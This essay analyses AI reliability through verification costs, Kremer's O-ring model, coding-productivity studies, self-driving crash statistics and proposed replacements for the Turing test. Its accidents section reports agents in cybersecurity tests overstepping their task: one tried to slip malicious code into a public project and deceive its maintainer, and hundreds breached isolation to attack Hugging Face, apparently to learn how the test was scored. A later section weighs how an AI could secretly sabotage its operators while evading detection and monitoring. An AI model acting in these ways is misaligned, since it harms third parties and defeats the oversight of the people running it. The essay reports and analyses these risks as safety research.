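Formal checking can be a huge job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Other cases are more manageable. OpenAI's model needed 88 hours to find the argument for its disputed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

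Without a formal proof, experts have to check the work. The First Proof test uses problems that its contributors had solved in their research but whose proofs they hadn't published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that its second round needed 30 referees for 39 submissions, with two or three reviewing each, and that people will have to repeat this effort for every new system.

Whether checking an AI system's answers saves time depends on how long a check takes and how often the system is right. Suppose a person needs time *T* to do a task and time *c* to check the system's answer, which is right with probability *p*. If she checks one answer and does the task herself when it is wrong, she spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average. This is less than *T* only if *c* is less than *pT*. For an hour-long task, the check must take under six minutes if the system is right 10% of the time, and under half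 an hour if it is right half the time.

Many professional tasks fail this test unless the system is already quite good. Somebody has to read a client's whole file to make sure that an accountant's summary of it has missed nothing. Checking only the summary takes less work, but it has a high *f*, because an incomplete summary can read just as well as a complete one.

Repetition also requires that failed attempts do no harm. An agent that is right one time in ten makes nine failed attempts, on average, before it succeeds. If it is writing a proof, those failures can be discarded, but an agent paying suppliers will have sent nine wrong payments before it sends a correct one. The check must therefore come before the action. For example, the agent could prepare the payments for a clerk to approve. This isn't always possible, because nobody can judge some actions, such as an offer in a negotiation,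 until the other side has reacted.

### When the best of many runs is enough

A high pass@k can become dependable output if several conditions hold together:

- The system sometimes succeeds at the particular task, and not just at others like it.
- The verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, *f* can be at most about 1% if half of the runs succeed, and about 0.1% if one in ten does.
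- The verifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the system. A second copy of the same model may well accept the first copy's misunderstanding.
- The verifier tests what the user actually needs, at a cost she can afford, before the answer has any effect.
- Somebody can take over, or the task can wait, when no run passes.

Much of the work on a firm's customer files could meet these conditions. The agent can work on a copy, and a simple program can check that no customer has disappeared and that everyone who refused advertising is still on the separate list. If a check fails, the firm deletes the copy and runs the agent again. But no program can determine from the files whether two records with the same name and different dates of birth belong to a father and son. Ten runs could all merge the records and all be wrong, so somebody will have to phone and ask.

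## Do transformative impact and danger require dependable AI?

A firm that wants its customer files in order needs a dependable result, whether the agent itself is dependable or the checks around it catch its errors. But AI might change the economy, or do serious harm, without being dependable, because some aims need only one success in many attempts, as when a thief tries a hundred car doors to find one unlocked.

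### What counts as transformative?

Karnofsky (2016) explained the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, a much more demanding meaning than "transformative" has in advertisements.

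The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts economic growth at about 0.2% a year before the Industrial Revolution and 2% after it. An economy takes about 350 years to double at 0.2% growth and 35 years at 2%. Another tenfold increase in the growth rate, to 20%, would double the economy about every four years.

Karnofsky thought his short definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a longer one. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

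- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

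Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, admitted that most people who came across the short version of the definition misunderstood it. An expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), instead asked about AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that this gives only a lower bound and that nobody has settled which work is economically useful. It finds Karnofsky's definition vague too, because it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like.

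These definitions require different amounts of reliability. To replace people in half of all work, AI would have to do the work well enough that employers didn't need the same people to correct it. Scientific research can tolerate more failures, because a chemist can fail with 99 compounds and still make an important discovery with the hundredth. Karnofsky also says that AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities, if it were good enough in a few important areas.

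### Why unreliable AI might change little

People are reluctant to hand over important work to a system that often gets it wrong. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their argument on this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to have its full effect.

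Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. The cars improved in a similar way, by collecting data as they drove and using it to drive better, but this took more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill somebody. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the "capability-reliability gap", and consider it a major barrier to useful AI agents.

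They also describe a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who doesn't yet know the patient has sepsis.

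Researchers once assumed that a machine that passed the Turing test could automate all sorts of complex tasks. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, language models can now arguably pass but only weakly meet that expectation, so the test has lost much of its significance.

However, reliability is only one of their reasons for expecting slow change. Much of what a firm knows isn't written down, so an AI system can't simply read it. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. A perfectly dependable AI system might face similar delays, so we can't conclude from slow adoption alone that unreliability is the cause.

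### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that progress towards reliability is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. By his rule of thumb, each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes about the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

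He had seen how misleading a demonstration can be. In about 2014, a friend took him for a ride in an early self-driving car from the company now called Waymo. The car drove perfectly around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. More than a decade later, he still didn't consider the problem solved, partly because people in remote centres help the cars more than passengers might expect.

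It is only Karpathy's impression that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Even if he is right, the rule of three implies that each nine takes ten times as many failure-free runs to confirm as the one before.

Patel raised several objections to the comparison with cars:

- A mistake on the road can kill, while most mistakes in office work can't. Karpathy replied that a mistake in important software can expose the personal data of millions of people, so programmers need to be similarly careful. He made an exception for casual programming.
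- Engineers spent much of those years teaching cars to recognise what they saw, and modern models already come with a lot of general knowledge. Karpathy wasn't sure how much this helped, since the models still have many gaps.
- Another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed and expected software to spread much faster.

Reliability may also be improving faster in AI agents than it did in self-driving cars. If time horizons double every four months and Ord's half-life model holds, an agent's failure rate on tasks of a fixed length falls tenfold in about 13 months, whereas each tenfold reduction took Tesla roughly two years. But the half-life model fits the data poorly at high success rates, which matter most here.

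### A product with ten stages

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in cold weather. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses this accident as a model to show how much reliability can matter when many people contribute to one product and a mistake in any one task can ruin it.

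He gave each worker a skill level *q*, the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after the worker has done her task. A worker with a *q* of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product 5% of the time. Or she might take 5% off its value every time. Leaving out machinery and other capital, and assuming that mistakes are independent:

expected value = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × full value

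With ten stages at 95% each, the product keeps only 60% of its value on average. At 99% each, it keeps 90%.

This makes an unreliable worker most costly to the firms that are otherwise most reliable. Suppose a firm replaces one of its ten workers with an AI system that has a *q* of 0.8. If all ten workers had a *q* of 0.99, the product's expected value falls from 90% to 73% of the maximum. If they were all at 0.8, the expected value stays at 11%. Kremer concluded that the best workers end up working with each other. By the same reasoning, careful firms should be the slowest to use unreliable AI for essential tasks, unless its low price makes up for the losses.

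The model depends on when mistakes are noticed. Kremer also considered production in steps, where workers can spot a ruined item and stop working on it. The table shows the average work needed per good product when there are ten stages and each goes right 95% of the time. The last row goes beyond Kremer's model.

| When somebody notices a mistake | Stages of work per good product |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 16.7 |
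| After each stage, but the item is ruined | 13.4 |
| After each stage, and that stage can be redone | 10.5 |

If a stage can be redone, a 5% error rate adds only about 5% to the work. This applies to copying a firm's customer files, but not to launching a space shuttle.

Kremer also assumed that quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for the lack of one good chef by hiring two mediocre ones. That is usually true of chefs, but AI runs are cheap, and many mediocre runs can replace one good one if there is a good verifier to check them. Much of the disagreement about AI's impact is about how much of the economy's work has such a verifier.

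Kremer found that when production happens in steps, the most skilled workers should do the last ones, because a late mistake destroys more work. In his example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and then Rembrandt painted the face and hands. Firms that use unreliable AI should similarly give it the early stages and have people do the later ones, which is roughly how programmers use it.

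### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how far AI's help with early stages carries through to the end. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and records of which AI tools the developers used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' work changed.

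The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task on their own. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
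| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for software, including Apple's and Google's. Most had more new apps than before, but use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps were poor or people hadn't yet discovered them, and the data can't show which.

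Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing the code. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other, and they estimate it at 0.25. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and above one, they can largely replace each other.

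A value of 0.25 sets a low ceiling. Let *θ* be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage supplies 1% more. If people's effort doesn't change and the previous stage multiplies its output by *A*, this stage multiplies its own output by:

(*θA*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. To raise output further, firms would need faster review or AI whose code needs less review.

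This is good evidence that people are a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that unreliable AI is the reason. In the model, unreviewed AI output has no value, so the need for review is partly an assumption. People also have to decide what to build and when to publish it, which would take time even if the code were perfect. The number of releases is also only a rough measure of output, since a company that publishes an update every month may put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and Demirer and colleagues warn that the figures may not apply to other industries.

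*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), another study, covering 160,000 developers, found a much smaller effect even on the amount of code. It reports that AI writes about 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States, but that this has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. AI can write a large share of the code without adding much to the total, because programmers would have written most of it anyway.

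### Why a few successes might be enough

If AI contributes discoveries rather than daily services, the people and machines that use the discoveries can supply the dependability. A taxi has to arrive safely on every journey, but an AI system has to discover a new antibiotic only once. Ordinary factories can then make the drug dependably for as long as people need it, without using the AI system again.

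Failed attempts in research often cost little as well. Suppose a laboratory pays $10,000 for each of 1,000 attempts, and only one in a hundred succeeds. If it can tell which ones succeeded, it has ten discoveries for $1 million each. GPT-6 Astra was already useful for mathematics when it solved two of 68 open problems, because Lean could reject the failures. Some economic theory also supports looking at the best results instead of the average. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines weak links within production with a "superstar effect". National income depends disproportionately on the most productive activities, because consumers can switch to what those activities produce.

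Outside mathematics, checking a discovery can take years. A possible drug has to go through trials, and more computing doesn't make patients recover faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that knowledge which depends on experiments with people or organisations can grow only as fast as society allows the experiments. If an AI system proposes 1,000 drugs and only ten work, trials that can handle 20 candidates a year would need 50 years to test them all. A system with a higher success rate would save much of that time, so reliability becomes more valuable the longer checking takes.

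Automating AI research could have the largest effect, because better models could speed up further research. AI already seems to speed up this work considerably, as METR estimated for Anthropic, but people still direct it. When Kirgis and colleagues left agents to do research on their own, the agents stuck to poor plans.

Bottlenecks limit this kind of progress, but it can still be large. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the hours in a research project and does that part ten times as fast, while people take as long as before to do the other 20%. The project then takes 28% as long, so research goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, research would go at most five times as fast. These gains are far larger than the 26% in the software example because the two calculations make different assumptions about how much of the work depends on people. Nobody has measured that share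 well for AI research.

Patel expects a jump in economic growth from AI that can fully replace a human worker. He argues that billions of copies could each start companies and invent things. He is describing future AI, and AI that could run a company from start to finish would presumably already be quite dependable. Karpathy doubts there will be such a jump. He expects AI to fail at some things, spread gradually and keep growth at about 2%, as computers did.

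The evidence so far fits Karpathy's view better, but most of it concerns AI as an assistant in ordinary work, where reliability matters a lot. We can infer little from it about what would happen if AI made an important discovery.

### Misuse

In many crimes, as in discovery, one success can make up for many failures. If an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%.

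That 30% matches a real test result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 out of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

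A model can do this without being especially reliable at each step. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a 96.3% success rate per step would give it a 30% chance of finishing. Mythos Preview completed 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three successful attempts. The seven failures therefore averaged about 18 steps, so most of them probably got well into the network before they stopped.

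Ten attempts don't give a precise rate, since the 95% confidence interval for 3 successes out of 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about even. According to gentic.news, a later version of the model finished the same attack in 6 out of 10 attempts and succeeded in 3 out of 10 at a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

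Real attacks differ from repeated runs of a simulation. A company that notices the first attempt can strengthen its defences before the second. Attempts may also succeed or fail together. If three companies in ten have a weakness that the model can always exploit and the other seven have none, a criminal who will take money from anybody still has a good chance of finding a victim by attacking ten companies. But a criminal targeting one particular company has only a 30% chance of breaking in, however often she tries.

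Someone misusing a model also needs some way to tell whether an attempt worked. A person who breaks into a network usually knows that she is in, but a person who asks a model for help with a weapon may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and a failed attempt could waste months of her work or injure her. An unreliable model is less dangerous for that kind of misuse, though an expert who can spot the mistakes would find it more useful.

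The defender has the opposite problem, because it must stop every attempt. A defence that stops 70% of attempts has only a 3% chance of stopping all of ten. To have a 90% chance, it must stop about 99% of attempts, or 99.99% if there are 1,000 of them. The same is true of a model's refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to a harmful request was nearly always a refusal, but over 10,000 tries it complied at least once with most of the requests.

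So misuse doesn't require dependable AI, but preventing it requires dependable safeguards.

### Accidents

A system failure can cause an accident that nobody intended, and the more often people use the system, the more failures there will be.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about accidents. They argue that error-prone AI is bad for business, so companies have a reason to control it, and regulators can deal with many of the exceptions. In their account of self-driving cars, Waymo has been the most careful and the most successful company, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that this might not work if competition pushes companies to take risks, or if one company is large enough to do enormous damage before it goes out of business.

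This reasoning applies to products people can choose not to buy. But in the summer of 2026, the most striking accidents happened during tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident that its staff discovered on 28 July. They had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the incident and has found no resulting real-world harm.

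Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine of the ten runs must have been of Mythos 5. The last column of this table shows the probability that a test of only nine runs would have missed the problem. A three-trial session of Kurzweil's wager has the same number of interviews.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance that nine runs would show none |
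|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 77% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | unknown |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 46% |

These percentages assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't. Some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left behind, and one agent took most of the actions in a single long series. When failures cluster like this, a small test is even more likely to miss them, so the 46% is probably too low.

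The rates also don't apply to ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain their behavior.

These were failures of judgement rather than skill, unlike a wrong account number. According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task and had no instructions to deceive anyone. AISI hadn't specifically told it not to, because it had thought models trained to behave well wouldn't need such instructions. Reliability depends partly on limits to how badly a system can fail, and those limits didn't hold here. A weaker agent with equally poor judgement would have done less, since it couldn't have got as far.

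In a larger incident earlier that month, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity test, had probably carried out the attack (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

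The agents influenced each other, so the 700 cases are closer to one accident than to 700 separate ones, and the 58% figure does not mean that each agent had a 58% chance of attacking Hugging Face. A test of nine really isolated agents might never have shown anything similar, because this kind of failure depended on contact between the agents.

AISI concludes from these incidents that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from public products. Customers' distrust of unreliable AI does little to prevent harm from internal research, since no customers are involved.

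### Sustained hidden action

A third danger is that an AI system might secretly work against the people who run it, over weeks or months. For example, it might sabotage research while seeming to help, or gradually gain access to systems it isn't supposed to use. This would require a kind of dependability that a single break-in doesn't.

Small risks of detection add up over a long plan, just as small errors do in a long job. If a plan takes 1,000 actions and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing the system, its chance of remaining undetected is 37%. The system would also have to keep its aims consistent across conversations and reliably tell whether anyone was watching. A system as inconsistent between runs as today's agents would probably make a revealing mistake early.

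More agents make some parts of such a plan easier and others harder. When 700 agents look for a way into a network, only one has to find it. But if each independently had a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that all 700 would go unnoticed would be less than 1 in 1,000.

Unreliability protects us only partly, however. A mistake exposes the system only if somebody notices it and takes it seriously, and an operator who dismisses a strange action as a glitch gives the system another chance. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, about three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A short plan also has fewer opportunities to fail. The protection weakens as developers make agents more dependable, which they are trying to do for good commercial reasons.

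Neither of the July incidents clearly shows this danger. The agents seem to have been trying to complete the tests they were given, rather than pursuing a long-term aim of their own, and AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. However, Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 case its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

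People could also lose control without any secret plan. Karpathy told Patel he thought the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of understanding and then of control, as people add automation everywhere and fewer of them know how it all works. This would require less dependable AI than months of successful deception would, but the systems would still have to work well enough for people to rely on them.

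### At least once or every time?

The measures pass@k and pass^k can describe all of these effects. What counts as a success depends on who wants what.

| Effect | What has to happen | Measure that matters |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people in work where mistakes are costly | Every task goes right, or somebody catches the mistake in time | High pass^k |
| AI makes a discovery that people can check | One attempt succeeds | High pass@k |
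| A criminal succeeds with AI's help | One attempt succeeds, and she can afford the failures | High pass@k |
| Safeguards prevent that crime | They stop every attempt | High pass^k, for the safeguards |
| AI causes a serious accident | One run does harm | Low pass^k, if success means doing no harm |
| AI works against its operators in secret for months | Every action escapes notice | High pass^k |

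Both measures matter for a network attack because all 32 steps must succeed within one attempt, but the attacker needs only one successful attempt. A modest improvement at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of success. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 96% would raise the chance of completing an attempt from about 3% to 27%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 29% to 96%.

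More reliable AI would therefore be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Agents will cause fewer accidents if they almost never overstep their instructions. But agents that almost never fail at a step will be more useful to criminals as well as employers, and better able to carry out a long plan of their own if they ever have one. Developers can make an agent less likely to fail without making it less likely to overstep. Mythos 5, for example, could keep working on a hard problem for days, but it overstepped in about one run out of five.

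## What would count as evidence of dependable performance?

An employer who wants few mistakes and a regulator who wants few accidents need to know how an AI system behaves over thousands of real tasks. Several people have proposed replacing Turing's interview with a test that comes closer to measuring this, usually by giving the machine work to do.

### Jobs, profits and working days

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress toward human-level AI. Nilsson's sample of jobs, reprinted by the Foresight Institute, includes paralegal, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those things. MIRI's *What is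 AGI?* (2013) treats the test as more demanding than two other practical tests for robots, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree.

A job can go on for years, so testing an AI system on the job could reveal much more about its reliability than an interview does. But whether it passes depends on what error rate is acceptable, and that varies by job. A dishwasher who breaks one plate in a thousand will probably keep her job, while a home health aide who gives the wrong medicine on one visit in a thousand might not.

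Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested testing a machine by its profits. As Fortune (2023) describes it, an AI system must turn $100,000 into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the product for sale. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports his prediction that AI would create and sell products by itself within two years. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, still describing the test as a milestone to watch for.

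The task is long and varied, but one success would be weak evidence of dependability. In a casino with fair odds, a gambler with $100,000 can have a 10% chance of leaving with $1 million. If 100 people each let an agent try to build a business and one makes $1 million, the other 99 may have lost everything. The test would be much more informative if the same agent had to succeed with ten different products.

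*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes the Turing-AGI test. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng has the judge keep the task secret beforehand because he thinks developers end up tuning their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly.

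Ng doesn't specify how many judges or tasks the test should have. If an operator takes 60 calls a day, it will take 180 in three days. Even if it handles all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. At a company that answers a million calls a year, that rate would mean more than 16,000 bad calls a year. The regular feedback also makes the test easier than unsupervised work.

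### When models judge each other

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, replaced the people in the test with AI models. A copy of model B questions an unknown partner in conversation. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and otherwise it is model A, instructed to imitate B. A passes if the questioner's chance of correctly identifying its partner is at most 1/2 + *ε*, where *ε* is a small allowance that the tester chooses.

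Nine models available in April 2026 played 2,160 of these games with one another, with 25 to 40 games for each pairing and at most 40 turns of questioning per game. Each model's score combined its success as imitator and as judge. The ranking was close to that of established benchmarks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at the top and the small model Ministral 8B at the bottom, so the games measure something related to general ability.

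These games also measure how well a model recognises style. Opus 4.6 detected Gemini imitating it in 22 of 40 games when Opus could ask any question. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told Opus to ignore style and identity and judge by ability, it detected Gemini in only 1 of 25 games. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, fooling the other models in 91% of games, but it recognised a copy of itself in only 7 of 39.

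In a smaller experiment, Opus 4.6 judged correctly 40% of the time after one question to Gemini and 90% of the time after three or more. This supports Jones and Bergen's suggestion that longer interviews would be more demanding. But a longer interview of this kind doesn't test whether the answers are right.

| Test | What it samples | How long | Has anyone run it? | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
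| Employment test | Ordinary jobs, some of them physical | As long as the job lasts | Only small parts, as in the Remote Labor Index | Rare failures, unless employers count them |
| Money-making test | One business, from idea to sales | Until it makes $1 million | Only smaller trials, such as Project Vend | How often the same agent would fail |
| Turing-AGI test | Work on a computer that a judge designs | Several days | No, only proposed | Rare failures and unsupervised work |
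| Test by Mitropolsky and colleagues | Conversations between models | Up to 40 turns | Yes, with nine models | Whether the model can do any real task dependably |

AI agents failed nearly all the freelance projects in the first Remote Labor Index, but the shop in Project Vend eventually became mostly profitable.

### From demonstration drives to crash rates

Self-driving cars are the fullest example of AI moving from impressive demonstrations to measured reliability. In October 2005, Stanley, a robotic car from Stanford University, won a desert race for driverless vehicles, and within ten years Karpathy had his faultless ride around Palo Alto. These drives showed that a car could drive itself. But a 100-mile drive without a crash only rules out crash rates above about one every 34 miles, and American drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles.

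That human figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles with trained drivers on board who could take over, and had been in 11 crashes, two with injuries. An earlier comparison had found that this was too little driving to show whether the cars injured fewer people than human drivers do, so Kalra and Paddock calculated how much would be enough.

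They started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than that, a fleet would have to drive this many miles without a death:

*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million

It would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

A real fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, so they also worked out how far it must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. With *x* deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive.

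*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a third RAND figure, 5 billion miles, as the distance needed to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. It objects that such calculations rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This is a fair warning about small counts, but it doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula above.

The number of years is easier to dispute than the number of miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. However, a fleet that large would presumably be carrying the public before anyone knew how safe it was. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before release, and that developers needed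 other methods and regulators rules that could change as evidence came in.

### What 271 million miles show

Google's project became Waymo, whose cars now carry passengers in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five metropolitan areas that Waymo's safety page covers. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in this table are approximate and are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

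| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's calculation was about deaths, while Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a useful comparison. The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common and the difference is large. The count of three serious crashes could partly reflect luck, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than expected.

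eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed nearly 100 million miles of the company's data and reached similar results. His analysis offers some reassurance about the statistics, though he worked from data that Waymo had released.

Analysts have also questioned how far the results apply, because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand and because catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). Waymo acknowledges that its cities get little snow and that it can't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the cars would show about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo makes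 no such adjustment for serious injuries, so that comparison may understate the cars' advantage.

The human figures also include drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock put alcohol's share of fatal crashes at 41%. Taking 41% off the expected 58 serious crashes leaves 34, and Waymo's three are still about 91% fewer. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that drunk drivers don't explain most of the difference.

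The reduction varied by type of crash. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car may be able to do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The results for individual cities also need careful interpretation. The company reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none, but they had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

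### What other AI systems could borrow

Waymo expanded its service over time, and companies could expand their use of other AI systems the same way. An airline might give its new AI assistant 1% of refund requests, have staff review every decision, and increase the share as the assistant's record grows.

How fast the airline can safely expand its use of the assistant depends on the kind of failure. If the assistant handles *n* requests without a serious failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. However large *n* is, the next stage could then have an average of up to 30 serious failures if it has ten times as many requests, or up to six if it has twice as many. The airline might tolerate six wrong refunds, but a hospital couldn't tolerate six fatal doses and would need staff to keep checking.

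Incident reporting is another useful precedent. American regulators require companies that run driverless cars to report crashes, including many minor ones, and they publish the reports. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. AISI's incident report was useful in the same way because it gave the number of runs as well as incidents. But a crash that sets off an airbag is hard to miss, and a passenger may never learn that an assistant wrongly refused her a refund. So the airline would also have to check a random sample of decisions that nobody complained about.

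Waymo's record applies to a defined operating domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The airline's domain could be refunds of up to $500 on domestic flights, with staff handling everything else. Ng instead wants judges to choose unfamiliar tasks to find out how general a system is. That is a sensible way to look for AGI, but a narrow domain makes it much easier to collect enough similar cases to estimate a failure rate.

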